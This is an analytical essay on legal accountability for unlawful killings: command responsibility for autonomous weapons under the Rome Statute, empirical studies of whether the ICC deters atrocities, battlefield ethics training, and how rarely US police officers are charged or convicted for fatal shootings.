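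Most scholars disagree. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, replies that effective control is a relationship between people. The trial judges in Bemba's case listed signs of it, such as the power to promote and discipline, and whether the commander represents an ideology his followers share. None of these signs makes sense for a drone. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a commander can withdraw a weapon or restrict it to a certain area, but Spadaro answers that commanders can do this with any weapon, including an artillery piece, which nobody considers a subordinate.

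She also argues that a commander could never fulfil his duty to punish a machine or refer it to prosecutors. The other side can reasonably reply that Article 28 refers to repressing crimes, which the Bemba trial judges understood to include restraining them, and that an officer can restrain a faulty weapon by patching it or taking it out of service.

The harder problem is that a commander can be liable for failing to prevent or repress a crime only if there was a crime. Buchan and Tsagourias offer two ways around this. One is that a weapon might have the necessary mental element. The Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will follow in the ordinary course of events, and they argue that a system which recognises a target and predicts its destruction has that awareness. Spadaro objects that the mental element is about blame, which only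 people can bear. Even if she is wrong, the argument covers little beyond cases like Sparrow's aircraft, which understood that the soldiers were surrendering. A weapon that mistook a clinic for a barracks would "know" only that it was destroying a barracks. It would have the same defence as a pilot who made that mistake, so there would still be no crime for its commander to answer for.

They would prefer to drop the mental element, so that a crime, for the purposes of command responsibility, is simply a forbidden act such as an attack on civilians. They compare the weapon to a soldier with a severe mental illness who kills civilians. The soldier may escape conviction, but a commander who saw the danger and let him go on patrol should not. This fits their broader theory that the doctrine punishes the commander's own dereliction of duty. The more common view is that the commander shares responsibility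 for what his subordinates did.

Spadaro replies that such excuses are the exception among soldiers, while no machine can ever be guilty. The case law mostly supports her, since the Orić appeal ruling required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the subordinate was criminally responsible. The ICC is not bound by that ruling and could read Article 28 differently.

Applying command responsibility to autonomous weapons would have the odd result that carelessness with them could be a war crime when the same carelessness with artillery is not. The test for military commanders is negligence, so an officer who carelessly sent an autonomous weapon into a town could be guilty if it killed civilians. An officer who shelled the town just as carelessly would be innocent, because a conviction for attacking civilians with artillery requires at least recklessness, and at the ICC usually intent or knowledge.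 One could defend this difference as a special duty of care for unpredictable weapons. Spadaro thinks it would be unjust to convict people merely because they were nominally in control, and proposes instead that armies keep a person in enough control of each weapon to be directly responsible for what it does.

### The operator's commander

Both sides agree that if a person uses an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime, his commander can be liable under the ordinary rules. If an operator sends a drone to kill prisoners and the colonel finds out and does nothing, the colonel can be liable even if the drone chose the order in which to attack them.

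They also largely agree on what a careful commander should do beforehand. Spadaro says he should understand the system well enough to judge whether it can be used lawfully, train its operators to recognise malfunctions and shut it down, limit where and for how long it operates, and demand reports on its attacks. Buchan and Tsagourias add testing, protection against tampering and lists of sites the weapon must not attack. They also say he should install an available update that would make it better at telling civilian targets from military ones. These precautions are sensible, and the commanders in Khan's air strike records usually did less.

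But a commander is criminally liable for neglecting them only if a subordinate commits a crime. If a weapon hits a school and nobody intended or foresaw it, the operator is innocent, and so is the officer above him. Heller accepts this and points out that the same is true when a soldier makes an honest mistake with an ordinary weapon. In the Kabul strike, for example, if the team that killed the aid worker and the children committed no crime, its commanders could not be guilty of failing to prevent one, however poorly they had supervised the team.

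Liability should be easier to establish after a second error. Spadaro says that one unlawful attack puts both the operator and his superior on notice, and the superior may have to ground the system until somebody fixes it. This notice helps to establish liability if recklessness is enough for the underlying crime, but it helps less at the ICC, which generally requires the offender to be virtually certain of the result. Suppose a drone is known to attack the wrong target once in every 50 launches. An operator who launches it again is taking a serious risk with other people's lives, but he is 98% sure that it will not attack the wrong target. If that means he lacks the mental element of the crime, his commander is not liable for it either.

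### Does the culprit need a name?

Many people work on or use an autonomous weapon, including programmers, testers, operators and the officers who approve its use. Critics worry that investigators may be unable to tell who is to blame, and so which commander had the duty to stop that person. Heller thinks this rarely matters. He quotes a passage from the Orić case saying that prosecutors need not name the perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit or group under the superior's control. A general could then be liable for the crime of an unknown operator, and a company executive for that of an unknown programmer. The only gap Heller sees is for an unidentified culprit who belongs to no chain of command, which should be very rare.

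The passage comes from the June 2006 trial judgment, although Heller's footnote attributes it to the appeals chamber. The appeals judges reversed the convictions in that case two years later, so it matters whether the rule survived.

Prosecutors argued on appeal that they could identify culprits by their membership of a group. The judges neither endorsed nor rejected this, but said that however precisely culprits must be identified, "their existence as such must be established". The argument failed on the facts, because the trial judges had not implicated any military policemen besides Krdžić, even as unnamed members of the force. Under a judgment excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, it is enough to specify the category or group to which the subordinates belong. Heller is therefore probably right that prosecutors don't need to name the subordinates.

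A commander can still be convicted only if a subordinate committed a crime, which is much harder to prove with software than with a rifle. If investigators find ten prisoners with their hands tied and bullets in their heads, and only one platoon was in the village, the bodies are strong evidence that somebody in the platoon committed murder. If an autonomous weapon destroys a clinic, the wreckage does not show that anybody committed a crime. A programmer may have known that the system confused clinics with barracks and kept quiet, or everyone may have believed the test results. To convict the general, a court would have to rule out the second possibility without knowing whose state of mind was at issue. It would also have to find that he knew or should have known of that person's crime, and after Orić, knowing that the weapon had hit a clinic may not be enough.

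Buchan and Tsagourias noticed the same difficulty but drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that because a court cannot establish the state of mind of someone it has not identified, the doctrine cannot require it to. But a court can sometimes infer intent from the way people died, as with the bound prisoners, so the two rules conflict mainly when the harm looks like an accident.

Good records would help establish what people did and knew. Heller expects an operator's orders or a programmer's changes to leave traces in the system. A message in which a tester warned that the software could not recognise clinics would show that someone knew of the problem and who had read the warning. Whether such a message reaches a court depends on who keeps the records. Someone deleted data from the British special forces server that military police had asked to have preserved.

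## What reduces unlawful killing by armed forces

The ICC has convicted few people, but it could still save lives if leaders considering a massacre take it seriously. Several political scientists have tried to find out whether they do, mostly by comparing how many civilians governments and rebels killed with and without the court's involvement.

### Governments that join the court

The best-known study, Jo and Simmons's *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* (2016), covers 101 states from 1989 to 2011, all of which had had a civil war at some point since 1945. For each state and year, it uses a count, based on media reports, of the civilians whom government forces deliberately killed. The count excludes people who die in attacks on military targets, so the study provides no evidence about mistaken air strikes. It also excludes killing on a small scale, generally fewer than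 25 deaths, and therefore most of the murders that military police investigate. Governments killed enough civilians to be counted in only about a tenth of the state-years.

The statistical model estimates how much each factor multiplies the expected number of deaths. The coefficient for ratifying the Rome Statute was −0.632, which multiplies expected deaths by e^−0.632, or 0.53. If a government that has not ratified would be expected to kill 100 civilians in a year, a similar government that has ratified would be expected to kill 53. This estimate is imprecise, because its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 32 to 89 deaths, so the true reduction could be about two thirds or only about a tenth.

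Jo and Simmons also studied 264 rebel groups, but a coding error duplicated some of that data. In a correction (Jo and Simmons 2017), they credited the political scientist Michael Broache with finding the error and published new results for rebels. The table shows how many killings the models predict for every 100 they would otherwise predict.

| | By governments | By rebels (corrected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
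| The state has ratified the Rome Statute | 53 | 171 |
| The ICC prosecutor takes one more action a year | 57 | 89 (marginal) |
| The state's own law on international crimes improves by one step | 61 | 93 (no clear effect) |

The original article had put the effect of prosecutors' actions on rebels at 83. To measure these actions, Jo and Simmons counted preliminary examinations, investigations and arrest warrants worldwide and averaged them over three years. Every state therefore has the same value in a given year, and anything else that reduced killing worldwide that year could look like an effect of those actions. Jo and Simmons checked whether wars were becoming less deadly and found no particular trend, but that doesn't rule out every other cause.

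Jo and Simmons suggest that a government might hold back because its leaders fear prison, or because they fear how voters, allies and donors will react if they break a rule that the court has made prominent. They call the second reason social deterrence, and their results suggest that it matters a great deal. Joining the court was associated with fewer killings where a government depended on foreign aid and the country was covered by the *New York Times*, whose coverage they took as a sign of donors' interest. Their model shows no reduction for governments under no such pressure. Losing aid is a penalty on the state, and it can deter a leader without anyone being convicted.

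### Did joining change anything?

Governments choose whether to join the court. A government that plans to massacre its opponents has a reason to stay out, and one that has just made peace may join because it has already decided to stop killing. Members would then kill fewer civilians than non-members even if the court had no effect.

Jo and Simmons tried to rule this out in several ways. They controlled for how democratic each state was, the quality of its legal institutions, whether it was at war and how many civilians rebels were killing there. They also controlled for signs of what each government wanted, such as whether it had held human rights trials or granted amnesties. They got similar results with matching, which compares years of membership only with years of non-membership that were similar on measured characteristics. But as they acknowledge, matching can't remove differences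 that nobody measured, and nobody can measure a government's private intentions.

*To prevent atrocities count on politics first*, an OpenGlobalRights critique of an earlier draft, emphasizes that Libya, Sri Lanka, Sudan and Syria carried out some of the largest atrocities of the period and did not join the court. The Security Council still referred Libya and Sudan to it, and the critique argues that the threat of prosecution failed in both. Those failures don't count against the finding about ratification, because neither state had ratified. The critique also points out that in many of the states that did join, killings had already fallen in the year or so before they joined, which Jo and Simmons conceded.

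Some governments may even join the court to use it against their enemies. Uganda's government asked it to pursue a rebel group, the Lord's Resistance Army, and the prosecutor obtained warrants against rebels but not against anyone in the Ugandan army, which had also committed atrocities. This could also explain the strange figure of 171 in the table. If governments are more likely to join when they face especially brutal rebels, membership will correlate with more killing by rebels without causing it.

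*International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention* (Dancy, 2024) compares each country with itself over time, using all countries from 1989 to 2020, and finds no clear effect of ratification. This method removes any lasting differences between states that joined and states that didn't. Jo and Simmons say that their own version of this comparison supported their result, so the two studies conflict. The true effect of joining is probably smaller than Jo and Simmons's main estimate, and it may be close to zero for governments that don't depend on outside money.

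Active ICC investigations are associated with fewer killings, but their effect is hard to isolate because the court tends to open them after the worst is over. In Dancy's data, a country under investigation has about 370 fewer deliberate killings of civilians a year than the model would otherwise predict, about seven times the average for all countries. The court opened its Darfur investigation in 2005, after the most intense killing of 2003 and 2004, and its Kenyan one two years after the election violence there had ended. Killings usually fall from a peak with or without an investigation. Dancy excluded Rwanda in 1994 for this reason, since the tribunal for Rwanda began work just after the genocide and would have appeared to prevent an enormous number of deaths. The countries he kept have the same problem in a milder form.

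### Rebels and the threat of arrest

Jo and Simmons found that the court restrains governments more than rebels. But Jacqueline McAllister, a political scientist whose work Dancy reviews, studied civil wars in Africa and found signs that the court deters rebels but none that it deters government forces. She thinks this is because the court can catch rebels more easily. A president controls the police who would have to arrest him, while a rebel leader's government may be willing to hand him over.

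McAllister's earlier work on the former Yugoslavia found that armed groups were more likely to respond to the threat of prosecution if they had a centralised structure and depended on supporters with liberal values. This makes sense because a leader who can't control his fighters can't stop them from killing, even if he fears prosecution, and a leader whose supporters admire the killing loses little when a court condemns it.

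Broache's research in the Democratic Republic of Congo shows how the threat of arrest can lead to more violence. He interviewed more than 50 current and former members of armed groups whose leaders the ICC had charged, and about 50 officials, activists and journalists. OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond deterrence* gives his account of Bosco Ntaganda, a rebel commander who had become a general in the Congolese army on the apparent understanding that the government would not arrest him. In March 2012 the ICC convicted his former superior, Thomas Lubanga, and foreign governments and campaigners renewed their calls for Ntaganda's arrest. Rumours spread that the United Nations was about to seize him. Some people who reportedly attended his meetings with other officers said he urged them to revolt. The mutiny that followed led to a new rebel group, M23, whose fighters killed civilians, raped and pillaged.

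A year later Ntaganda lost a power struggle inside M23, walked into the American embassy in Rwanda and asked to go to The Hague. More than 750 fighters loyal to him fled to Rwanda, and over 240 others surrendered to the UN. M23 also lost access to his money and contacts, and by the end of 2013 the Congolese army and a UN brigade had defeated it. Deterrence explains little of this, since Ntaganda surrendered out of fear of his rivals. The effect was closer to incapacitation, because his removal weakened the group.

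Broache doesn't think the court was the main cause of either the mutiny or the defeat. The army had integrated former rebels badly, and the UN brigade played a large part in defeating M23. The improvement did not last. M23 took up arms again in 2021 and captured the city of Goma in January 2025, while Ntaganda was serving a 30-year sentence.

*Justice v. The Terminator*, a recent draft by Jo, Simmons and Park named after Ntaganda's nickname, examines International Criminal Court warrants and killings by armed groups between 1989 and 2019. They argue that a warrant reduces killing only if the group's support is already weak or becomes weak, and they describe the effects they find as modest. A group with diamonds to sell and a friendly government across the border can ignore a warrant. But if a sponsor is having doubts, a warrant gives it a reason to withdraw, which leaves the group with less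 money and more need of help from local people. M23 lost Rwanda's backing around the time of Ntaganda's surrender, after the United States and the European Union had cut aid to Rwanda.

*Without an army* also concludes that ICC charges have reduced atrocities by groups connected to the people charged, even though the court has struggled to catch and convict them. *Double Bound* (Kim 2026) describes how differently rebel groups have responded to the threat of prosecution. The Séléka in the Central African Republic sought a settlement, the Justice and Equality Movement in Sudan escalated its violence, and the Lord's Resistance Army faded away.

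### Leaders with more to fear than a trial

The political scientist Kate Cronin-Furman doubts that the risk of an international trial can deter the people who plan atrocities. According to Jo and Simmons, she argues partly that the court rarely catches anyone and doesn't punish severely enough. *Effective Threat Ineffective Action* (2026) describes another part of her argument, that leaders who order atrocities as a tactic have "overriding interests" in them. For example, a president who expects to be overthrown and killed unless he crushes a rebellion won't be deterred by a small chance of being imprisoned in comfortable conditions in the Netherlands ten years later.

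This is a strong argument about presidents fighting for survival, but it applies much less to a colonel who tolerates murders because stopping them would be inconvenient. He gains little from the killings, so even a modest risk to his career might persuade him to stop them. The cross-country studies can't test this, because they mostly count killings that leaders ordered or wanted.

Kenya shows how a leader's interests can work against the International Criminal Court (ICC). For *Unpacking the Deterrent Effect of the International Criminal Court*, Dutton and Alleblas interviewed former officials, journalists, academics and activists in Nairobi in 2015. Kenya joined the ICC in 2005, but this did not prevent the violence after the 2007 election, which politicians helped organise and which killed more than 1,000 people. Charges against six prominent Kenyans seem to have had some deterrent effect.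 Two of the accused, Uhuru Kenyatta and William Ruto, then won the presidency and deputy presidency in 2013. The prosecutor later dropped the case against Kenyatta, complaining of interference with witnesses and obstruction by the state. Dutton and Alleblas conclude that the charges may also have led officials to commit abuses to gain or keep the power they needed to defeat the court. They could not confirm any lasting change in norms.

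Kenya's 2013 election was much less violent than the one in 2007. The alliance between Kenyatta and Ruto may explain this better than fear of prison does. They had been on opposite sides in 2007 but ran together in 2013, partly on a promise to resist foreign interference. The International Criminal Court's charges against both men helped bring the alliance about.

A study of rape and other sexual violence by government forces also shows signs of harm. In *Can the International Criminal Court prevent sexual violence in armed conflict?*, Broache and Kore (2023) analysed civil conflicts from 1989 to 2018. They found that the court's jurisdiction and its actions in other countries had negligible effects, but that government forces committed more sexual violence where it intervened directly. The intervention may have caused the increase, but the court also chooses severe conflicts, and investigators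 and journalists who follow it may uncover rapes that would otherwise have gone unrecorded. Counts of killings should suffer less from this recording problem because a death leaves a body.

According to a recent overview in Just Security, ICC intervention appears to deter atrocities but mostly fails to help settle ongoing wars. That is a reasonable reading of the average result, but it is less useful for predicting the court's effect in a particular war, because studies disagree about whether it is governments or rebels that respond, and the clearest account of one group's reactions includes a mutiny.

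### Do sentences teach or frighten?

Dancy mainly asks why international courts might reduce killing. He reasons that if courts deter killing through fear, killings should fall when the risk of prosecution rises, as when a court gains jurisdiction or opens an investigation. Sentences come years later, when anyone paying attention already knows that the court arrests people, and criminologists have found that longer sentences add little deterrence. If killings fall as sentences accumulate, he argues, the courts are probably having an expressive effect, by publicly condemning atrocities and strengthening the norm against them.

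To test this, he scored every sentence imposed by an international court from 1 (less than a year) to 6 (life) and added up the scores over time by the convicted person's nationality. He then did the same for regions and for the world, and compared the totals with deliberate killings of civilians.

| As these rise, killings of civilians | In the same country | Across the region | Across the world |
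| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trials begun | Fall | No clear change | Rise |
| Sentences | Fall | Fall | Fall |

Only court sentences are associated with fewer killings at all three levels. Dancy therefore concludes that international courts generally prevent violence by expressing norms, though deterrence works in some specific situations.

The conclusion may be right, but his evidence for it is thin. The worldwide totals are the same for every country in a given year, and both can only go up. When two totals rise together for thirty years, it is very hard to separate their effects statistically, and the estimates often come out positive for one and negative for the other. The table shows this pattern for the world as a whole. Taken literally, the estimates would mean that starting trials in The Hague causes massacres elsewhere and finishing them prevents massacres, which is hard to believe.

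The result within countries has a simpler explanation. Courts handed down most of the sentences for crimes in the former Yugoslavia after the wars had ended, so the total grew while few people were being killed. Dancy controls for whether a conflict is under way, but a country just out of a war differs in other ways from one long at peace.

Sentences may also frighten people. Dancy accepts that this objection is fair but answers that severity doesn't deter. But a sentence also shows that a case can be completed, which anyone who watched the Kenyan cases collapse had reason to doubt. His models don't measure whether fighters in other countries had heard of the sentences or changed their views on killing civilians.

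### What soldiers say about themselves

None of this research deals with a soldier who kills a prisoner against his government's wishes. The opinions of his sergeant and friends probably matter more to him than anything a judge in The Hague does. Researchers can't easily count such killings, so they ask soldiers about their attitudes and about lesser kinds of abuse.

In the late summer and autumn of 2006, a US Army mental health team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property, when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a member of their unit for injuring or killing an innocent civilian.

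These answers help explain why so few cases reach a court. An investigation usually depends on somebody in the unit talking, and about half of the potential witnesses said in an anonymous survey that they would not. The share who would stay silent is probably higher, because it is easier to say you would report a friend than to do it.

The survey also found that troops who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or had signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. This is only a correlation, and troops in heavy fighting also meet more civilians in dangerous circumstances. But it fits the finding that the threat of punishment influences people less in emotionally charged situations.

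### Ethics training in the middle of a war

One brigade's commanders tried to change these attitudes with ethics training. Warner and colleagues describe the results in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (*The Lancet*, 2011). The brigade had about 3,500 soldiers and was seven or eight months into a 15-month tour of Iraq when the training began in December 2007. Soldiers watched short film scenes and discussed them with their own leaders. The researchers anonymously surveyed one random sample of soldiers before the training and another about three months after it.

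| | Before (397 soldiers) | After (421 soldiers) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had damaged or destroyed private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Would report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

If soldiers did what they said they would, the second change would raise the chance of a report by more than 60% where a single comrade sees a killing. The expected sanction would rise with it, even if investigators, prosecutors and judges changed nothing. Few reforms that armies have tried could do as much in three months.

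There was no comparison group of untrained soldiers, so we can't separate the effect of the training from anything else that changed during the deployment. The amount of fighting may have changed, for example, and Warner and colleagues found that combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct. (Post-traumatic stress did not predict misconduct once they took combat into account.) The training also taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. A soldier who has just been told that decent soldiers don't damage property may be less willing to admit that he did, because anonymity protects him from punishment but not from embarrassment. Even if the training reduces damage to houses, we can't assume that it reduces murder by the same proportion.

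A randomised trial would solve some of these problems. An army could train half of its companies in the first month and the rest three months later, then compare the two groups using complaints from local people as well as soldiers' own answers. The trial would add little to the cost of the training.

For *The Roots of Restraint in War* (2018), researchers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) studied how norms spread in the Australian and Philippine armies and in armed groups in countries including Mali, South Sudan and Colombia. A 2004 ICRC study had recommended that armies rely on clear rules, orders and penalties, because fighters' values tend to give way in combat. The 2018 report revised that advice, arguing that law works better when combined with the values behind it. It also argued that restraint lasts longer when it becomes part of a soldier's identity, so that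 he refuses to kill a prisoner because "that's not who we are" and not only because it's illegal.

This is a plausible account of expressive effects within a unit, but case studies can't measure how many deaths a stronger identity prevents. The ICRC also warned that informal pressures among soldiers can undermine what their instructors teach. Australia's special forces had formal training in the laws of war, but the junior soldiers in the Brereton report allegedly learned a different norm from their patrol commanders. A close-knit unit can teach either norm, so cohesion and loyalty protect civilians only if the sergeants want to protect them.

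### Fear, shame and learning without soldiers

An autonomous weapon can't fear arrest or feel ashamed, but this makes less difference to organised massacres than one might expect, because human leaders would still decide to carry them out. A government that would lose aid for killing villagers with infantry could also lose it for killing them with autonomous drones, and donors can cut aid without proving what anyone intended or knew.

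Replacing fighters with drones would weaken the effects of accountability that depend on followers. Fighters can desert when a warrant discredits their commander, refuse an order to shoot prisoners, or tell a journalist about the shooting afterwards. About 1,000 M23 fighters fled or gave themselves up after Ntaganda surrendered, partly because they were loyal to him and no longer trusted the men who had forced him out.

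Supporters of autonomous weapons can also cite this evidence. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has used the 2006 survey to argue that machines might eventually treat civilians better than soldiers do, because machines don't get angry or want revenge. An engineer who finds a fault could also correct it in every drone at once, while Warner's brigade had to persuade 3,500 people in small groups, and soldiers take what they learned with them when they rotate home. But a machine without anger will still carry out a cruel order, and somebody has to look for faults and pay to fix them. Neither the Army survey nor Warner's study covered the engineers and officers who would have to do that.

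## How often police officers are punished

An unlawful killing by police in an American city should be much easier to prove than one by soldiers in Iraq or Afghanistan, where military police often reached the scene late or never. City detectives can usually get there within hours, a pathologist examines the body, neighbours can call a lawyer or a newspaper, and many officers wear cameras.

### Killings, charges and convictions

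American police forces publish little about the people they kill, so the advocacy group Campaign Zero compiles a yearly count, largely from local news. Its *U.S. Police Violence in 2025* (2026) reports at least 1,314 deaths in 2025, 5% fewer than the year before. News From The States notes that this count leaves out deaths during immigration enforcement. By February 2026 prosecutors had charged officers over 15 of the killings, or about 1%. That share will probably grow, because charges often come a year or more after a death. Campaign Zero now thinks about 4% of killings lead to charges, up from earlier estimates of 2%.

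Philip Stinson, a criminologist and former police officer at Bowling Green State University, keeps a narrower count that goes back further. It covers state and local officers charged with murder or manslaughter for shooting someone dead on duty, and leaves out federal agents. Illinois Times reported his figures as of 6 November 2025:

| Since the beginning of 2005 | Officers |
| --- | --- |
| Charged | 211 |
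| Case concluded | 171 |
| Convicted of any offence | 73 |
| Convicted of murder | 11 |
| Convicted of some form of manslaughter | 37 |
| Convicted only of something else, such as reckless homicide or official misconduct | 25 |

By mid-April 2026 there were 12 murder convictions and 38 manslaughter convictions of police officers, according to Axios' *What reckless homicide means in the Jason Meade verdict* (2026). Prison sentences averaged 15 years for murder and four and a half years for the lesser offences.

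On-duty American police shoot and kill 900 to 1,300 people each year, or 19,000 to 27,000 over the period of Stinson's count. That means prosecutors charged about one officer for every 100 fatal shootings, and courts convicted one for every 260 to 370.

Many of the shootings were lawful, so this figure doesn't measure how often wrongdoing goes unpunished. About 52% of the people police killed in 2025 had a firearm, and Campaign Zero classes only 22% as unarmed. Whether someone was armed is only a rough guide to whether the officer was in the wrong. The unarmed group includes people holding replica guns, whom an officer may reasonably shoot, and an officer can also murder a man who has a knife in his pocket. *On-Duty Shootings* (Stinson and Wentzlof, 2019) reports that nearly a third of the 104 officers charged by June 2019 had shot someone who had a dangerous weapon.

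If 4% of the 2025 killings eventually lead to charges, prosecutors will bring about 53 cases. If two thirds of those involve an unarmed victim, someone will be charged in about 35 of the roughly 290 unarmed deaths, or 12%. At the usual conviction rate, about 5% of the unarmed deaths would end in a conviction. This calculation mixes two datasets with different definitions, so it shows only that the rate is probably closer to 5% than to 50% or 0.1%.

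Prosecutors have become much more willing to charge officers. They charged about seven a year up to June 2019 and about 17 a year from then until November 2025. The conviction rate barely changed, at 44% of officers whose cases ended in the first period and 42% of those whose cases ended in the second, so prosecutors may earlier have been passing over cases they could have won. Alternatively, body cameras may have improved the evidence, or jurors may trust the police less than they did.

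### What a reasonable officer would have done

The main legal test for police force comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). The case began in 1984, when Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed orange juice, hurried into a shop in Charlotte, North Carolina, saw a long queue and hurried out again. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car Graham was in. By the time the police let him go, he had a broken foot. The Supreme Court held that judges must ask whether the force was reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. They must also allow for how quickly officers have to decide. The officer's intentions, good or bad, don't affect whether the force was lawful.

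Some courts used to apply this test only to the last moments before a shot. Near Houston in 2016, an officer stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls, jumped onto the sill of his car as it began to move, and shot him about two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds, when the officer was clinging to a moving car and plainly in danger. In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously told them to consider everything that led up to the shot, but it did not decide whether an officer who created the danger can still use it to justify shooting.

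These are constitutional rules, which families mostly use in civil suits. Murder trials follow state law, which usually sets a similar test, as in the trial of Sean Grayson, a sheriff's deputy in Illinois. In July 2024 Grayson went to Sonya Massey's home after she called the police about a prowler, and shot her in her kitchen as she held a pot of hot water. The jury seems to have accepted that he believed he was defending himself, but found the belief unreasonable. In Illinois that makes the killing second-degree murder, which a judge can punish with probation or four to 20 years in prison. First-degree murder would have meant at least 45 years.

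Two Ohio officers were recently convicted of reckless homicide for fatal shootings. Jason Meade, a deputy, shot Casey Goodson Jr. in the back in 2020 and said that Goodson had pointed a gun at him. There was no video. One jury could not agree on any charge, and in May 2026 a second convicted Meade of reckless homicide but could not agree on murder. The offence carries at most three years in prison. Ricky Anderson, who shot Donovan Lewis, got three years' probation for the same offence in November (Vugrincic, 2026, *Retired Columbus police officer who shot Donovan Lewis*). He had entered an Alford plea, which means he pleaded guilty without admitting the crime. Courts can therefore punish officers without proof that they killed intentionally, but the penalty may be very light.

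### Why prosecutors seldom charge

A local prosecutor needs the police to gather evidence and testify in nearly all of her other cases. If she charges one officer, she may lose the cooperation of his colleagues, and in many places she also has to win elections in which the police union endorses candidates. Stinson told Illinois Times that until about 2013, investigators and prosecutors did not look closely at police shootings because they assumed the officer was justified. The lack of charges in those years is therefore weak evidence that the shootings were lawful.

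Prosecutors who do pursue a case can also fail. Some have told Stinson that grand juries, the panels of citizens who decide whether to indict, refuse to indict officers in these cases. Trial juries are reluctant to second-guess an officer's quick decision, and judges seem no more willing to do so. Of the 45 officers whose cases had ended without a conviction by June 2019, juries had acquitted 23 and judges sitting alone had acquitted nine. No judge sitting alone had convicted an officer. A prosecutor who expects to lose has a defensible reason not to charge, even if she thinks the officer is guilty.

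Other officers are often the only witnesses. The second deputy in Massey's kitchen first wrote that he too had feared the hot water, but several weeks later he told state police that he had actually been afraid of Grayson's behavior. Body camera footage appears to have been crucial to Grayson's conviction, as helmet camera footage was in Blackman's court martial.

Two cases from 2026 show that a prosecution can begin quickly when there is video and the investigators don't work for the officer's own force. Associated Press' *Pennsylvania police officer charged with voluntary manslaughter in killing of college student* (2026) reports that the district attorney's own detectives investigated the death of a 22-year-old on 23 August. They found that he had his hands up and no weapon, and that the officer was behind a car at a safe distance and had a Taser he didn't use. The district attorney announced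 the charge nine days after the shooting. In Connecticut, the state's inspector general set out the case against a Hartford officer, Joseph Magnano, less than three months after he killed Steven Jones (ABC News' *Former Hartford police officer charged with manslaughter in fatal shooting* (2026)). These are two of the year's clearest cases, so they don't show that independent investigators would charge many more officers.

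### Immigration agents in Minneapolis

Independent investigators can do little without evidence. In January 2026, federal immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed Renee Good, wounded Julio Sosa-Celis a week later, and then killed Alex Pretti. The Brennan Center's *When States Can Prosecute Federal Agents* (2026) says videos show that Pretti was disarmed and restrained on the ground when agents shot him. ProPublica reports that local officials proposed a joint investigation of Good's death, as they had after earlier shootings by federal agents, but the Trump administration refused. It also rejected their written demands for evidence in all three cases, so they sued. *Metro Surge shootings* (Wermus, 2026) reports that federal officials didn't hand over hard drives of withheld evidence until July.

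State prosecutors who charge federal agents also have to overcome a special defence. Federal agents can be prosecuted under state criminal law, but because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, a state can't punish an agent for doing what his federal duties required. Courts generally ask whether the agent was acting within his authority and reasonably thought his actions were necessary. If the defence succeeds, the case is dismissed without going to a jury.

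In mid-September, the county had still not decided whether to charge the agents who killed Renee Good and Alex Pretti (Sledge, *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms*, 2026). In late October, Pretti's mother was still asking for her son's killers to face justice (Common Dreams, *We Want Our Son's Killers Brought to Justice*, 2026).

Christian Castro, the Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officer who shot Sosa-Celis, has faced more legal trouble, although Sosa-Celis survived. The county charged Castro with assault in May. He was in Texas, and in August a federal judge refused to order the state to send him to Minnesota (Associated Press' *Judge denies Minnesota bid to extradite ICE officer from Texas* (2026)). Federal prosecutors then decided not to charge him with civil rights violations (MPR News' *Feds decline to charge ICE agent in Minneapolis shooting*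 (2026)). Days later they charged him with lying about the shooting. Lucas and Bustillo (2026), in *ICE officer faces federal charges for lying over shooting of Venezuelan immigrant*, call this a rare attempt by the Justice Department to hold an immigration officer accountable. He pleaded not guilty (Hunter (2026), in *ICE agent pleads not guilty to making false statements about Minneapolis shooting*). A lie is often easier to prove than an unlawful shooting, because the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the officer's fear was unreasonable.

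States have also charged other agents over incidents in which nobody died. Minnesota accused a second ICE agent, Gregory Morgan, of brandishing a gun at other vehicles while driving (Talking Points Memo's *Minnesota Sets Up Battle With Feds to Prosecute ICE Agents*). Prosecutors near Chicago charged an off-duty agent with battery for throwing a 68-year-old protester to the ground, and an immigration officer in Colorado faces an assault charge (OPB's *Assault charge for immigration officer in Colorado could test immunity provisions* (2026)).

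### Who pays when a family sues

A family can sue even if prosecutors bring no charges, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case. Criminal and civil cases can end very differently, as they did after police killed Breonna Taylor during a raid in Louisville in 2020. Her boyfriend fired once as officers broke in, so prosecutors considered the officers' return fire justified and charged nobody for the shots that killed her. One officer is in prison for firing blindly into her apartment. Federal prosecutors also accused officers of falsifying the search warrant application, but the Justice Department decided in March 2026 to drop its remaining cases. The city paid her family $12 million (Elrahal, 2026, *News Roundup*).

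Police officers almost never pay anything toward settlements and judgments in civil rights cases against them. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, collected records from 44 of the largest American police forces for *Police Indemnification* (2014). Between 2006 and 2011, about 9,225 civil rights cases against their officers ended in a settlement or judgment for the plaintiff. Officers paid something in 0.4% of the cases, and their contributions made up 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received. Governments paid the rest, a practice called indemnification, even for officers they had fired or prosecuted.

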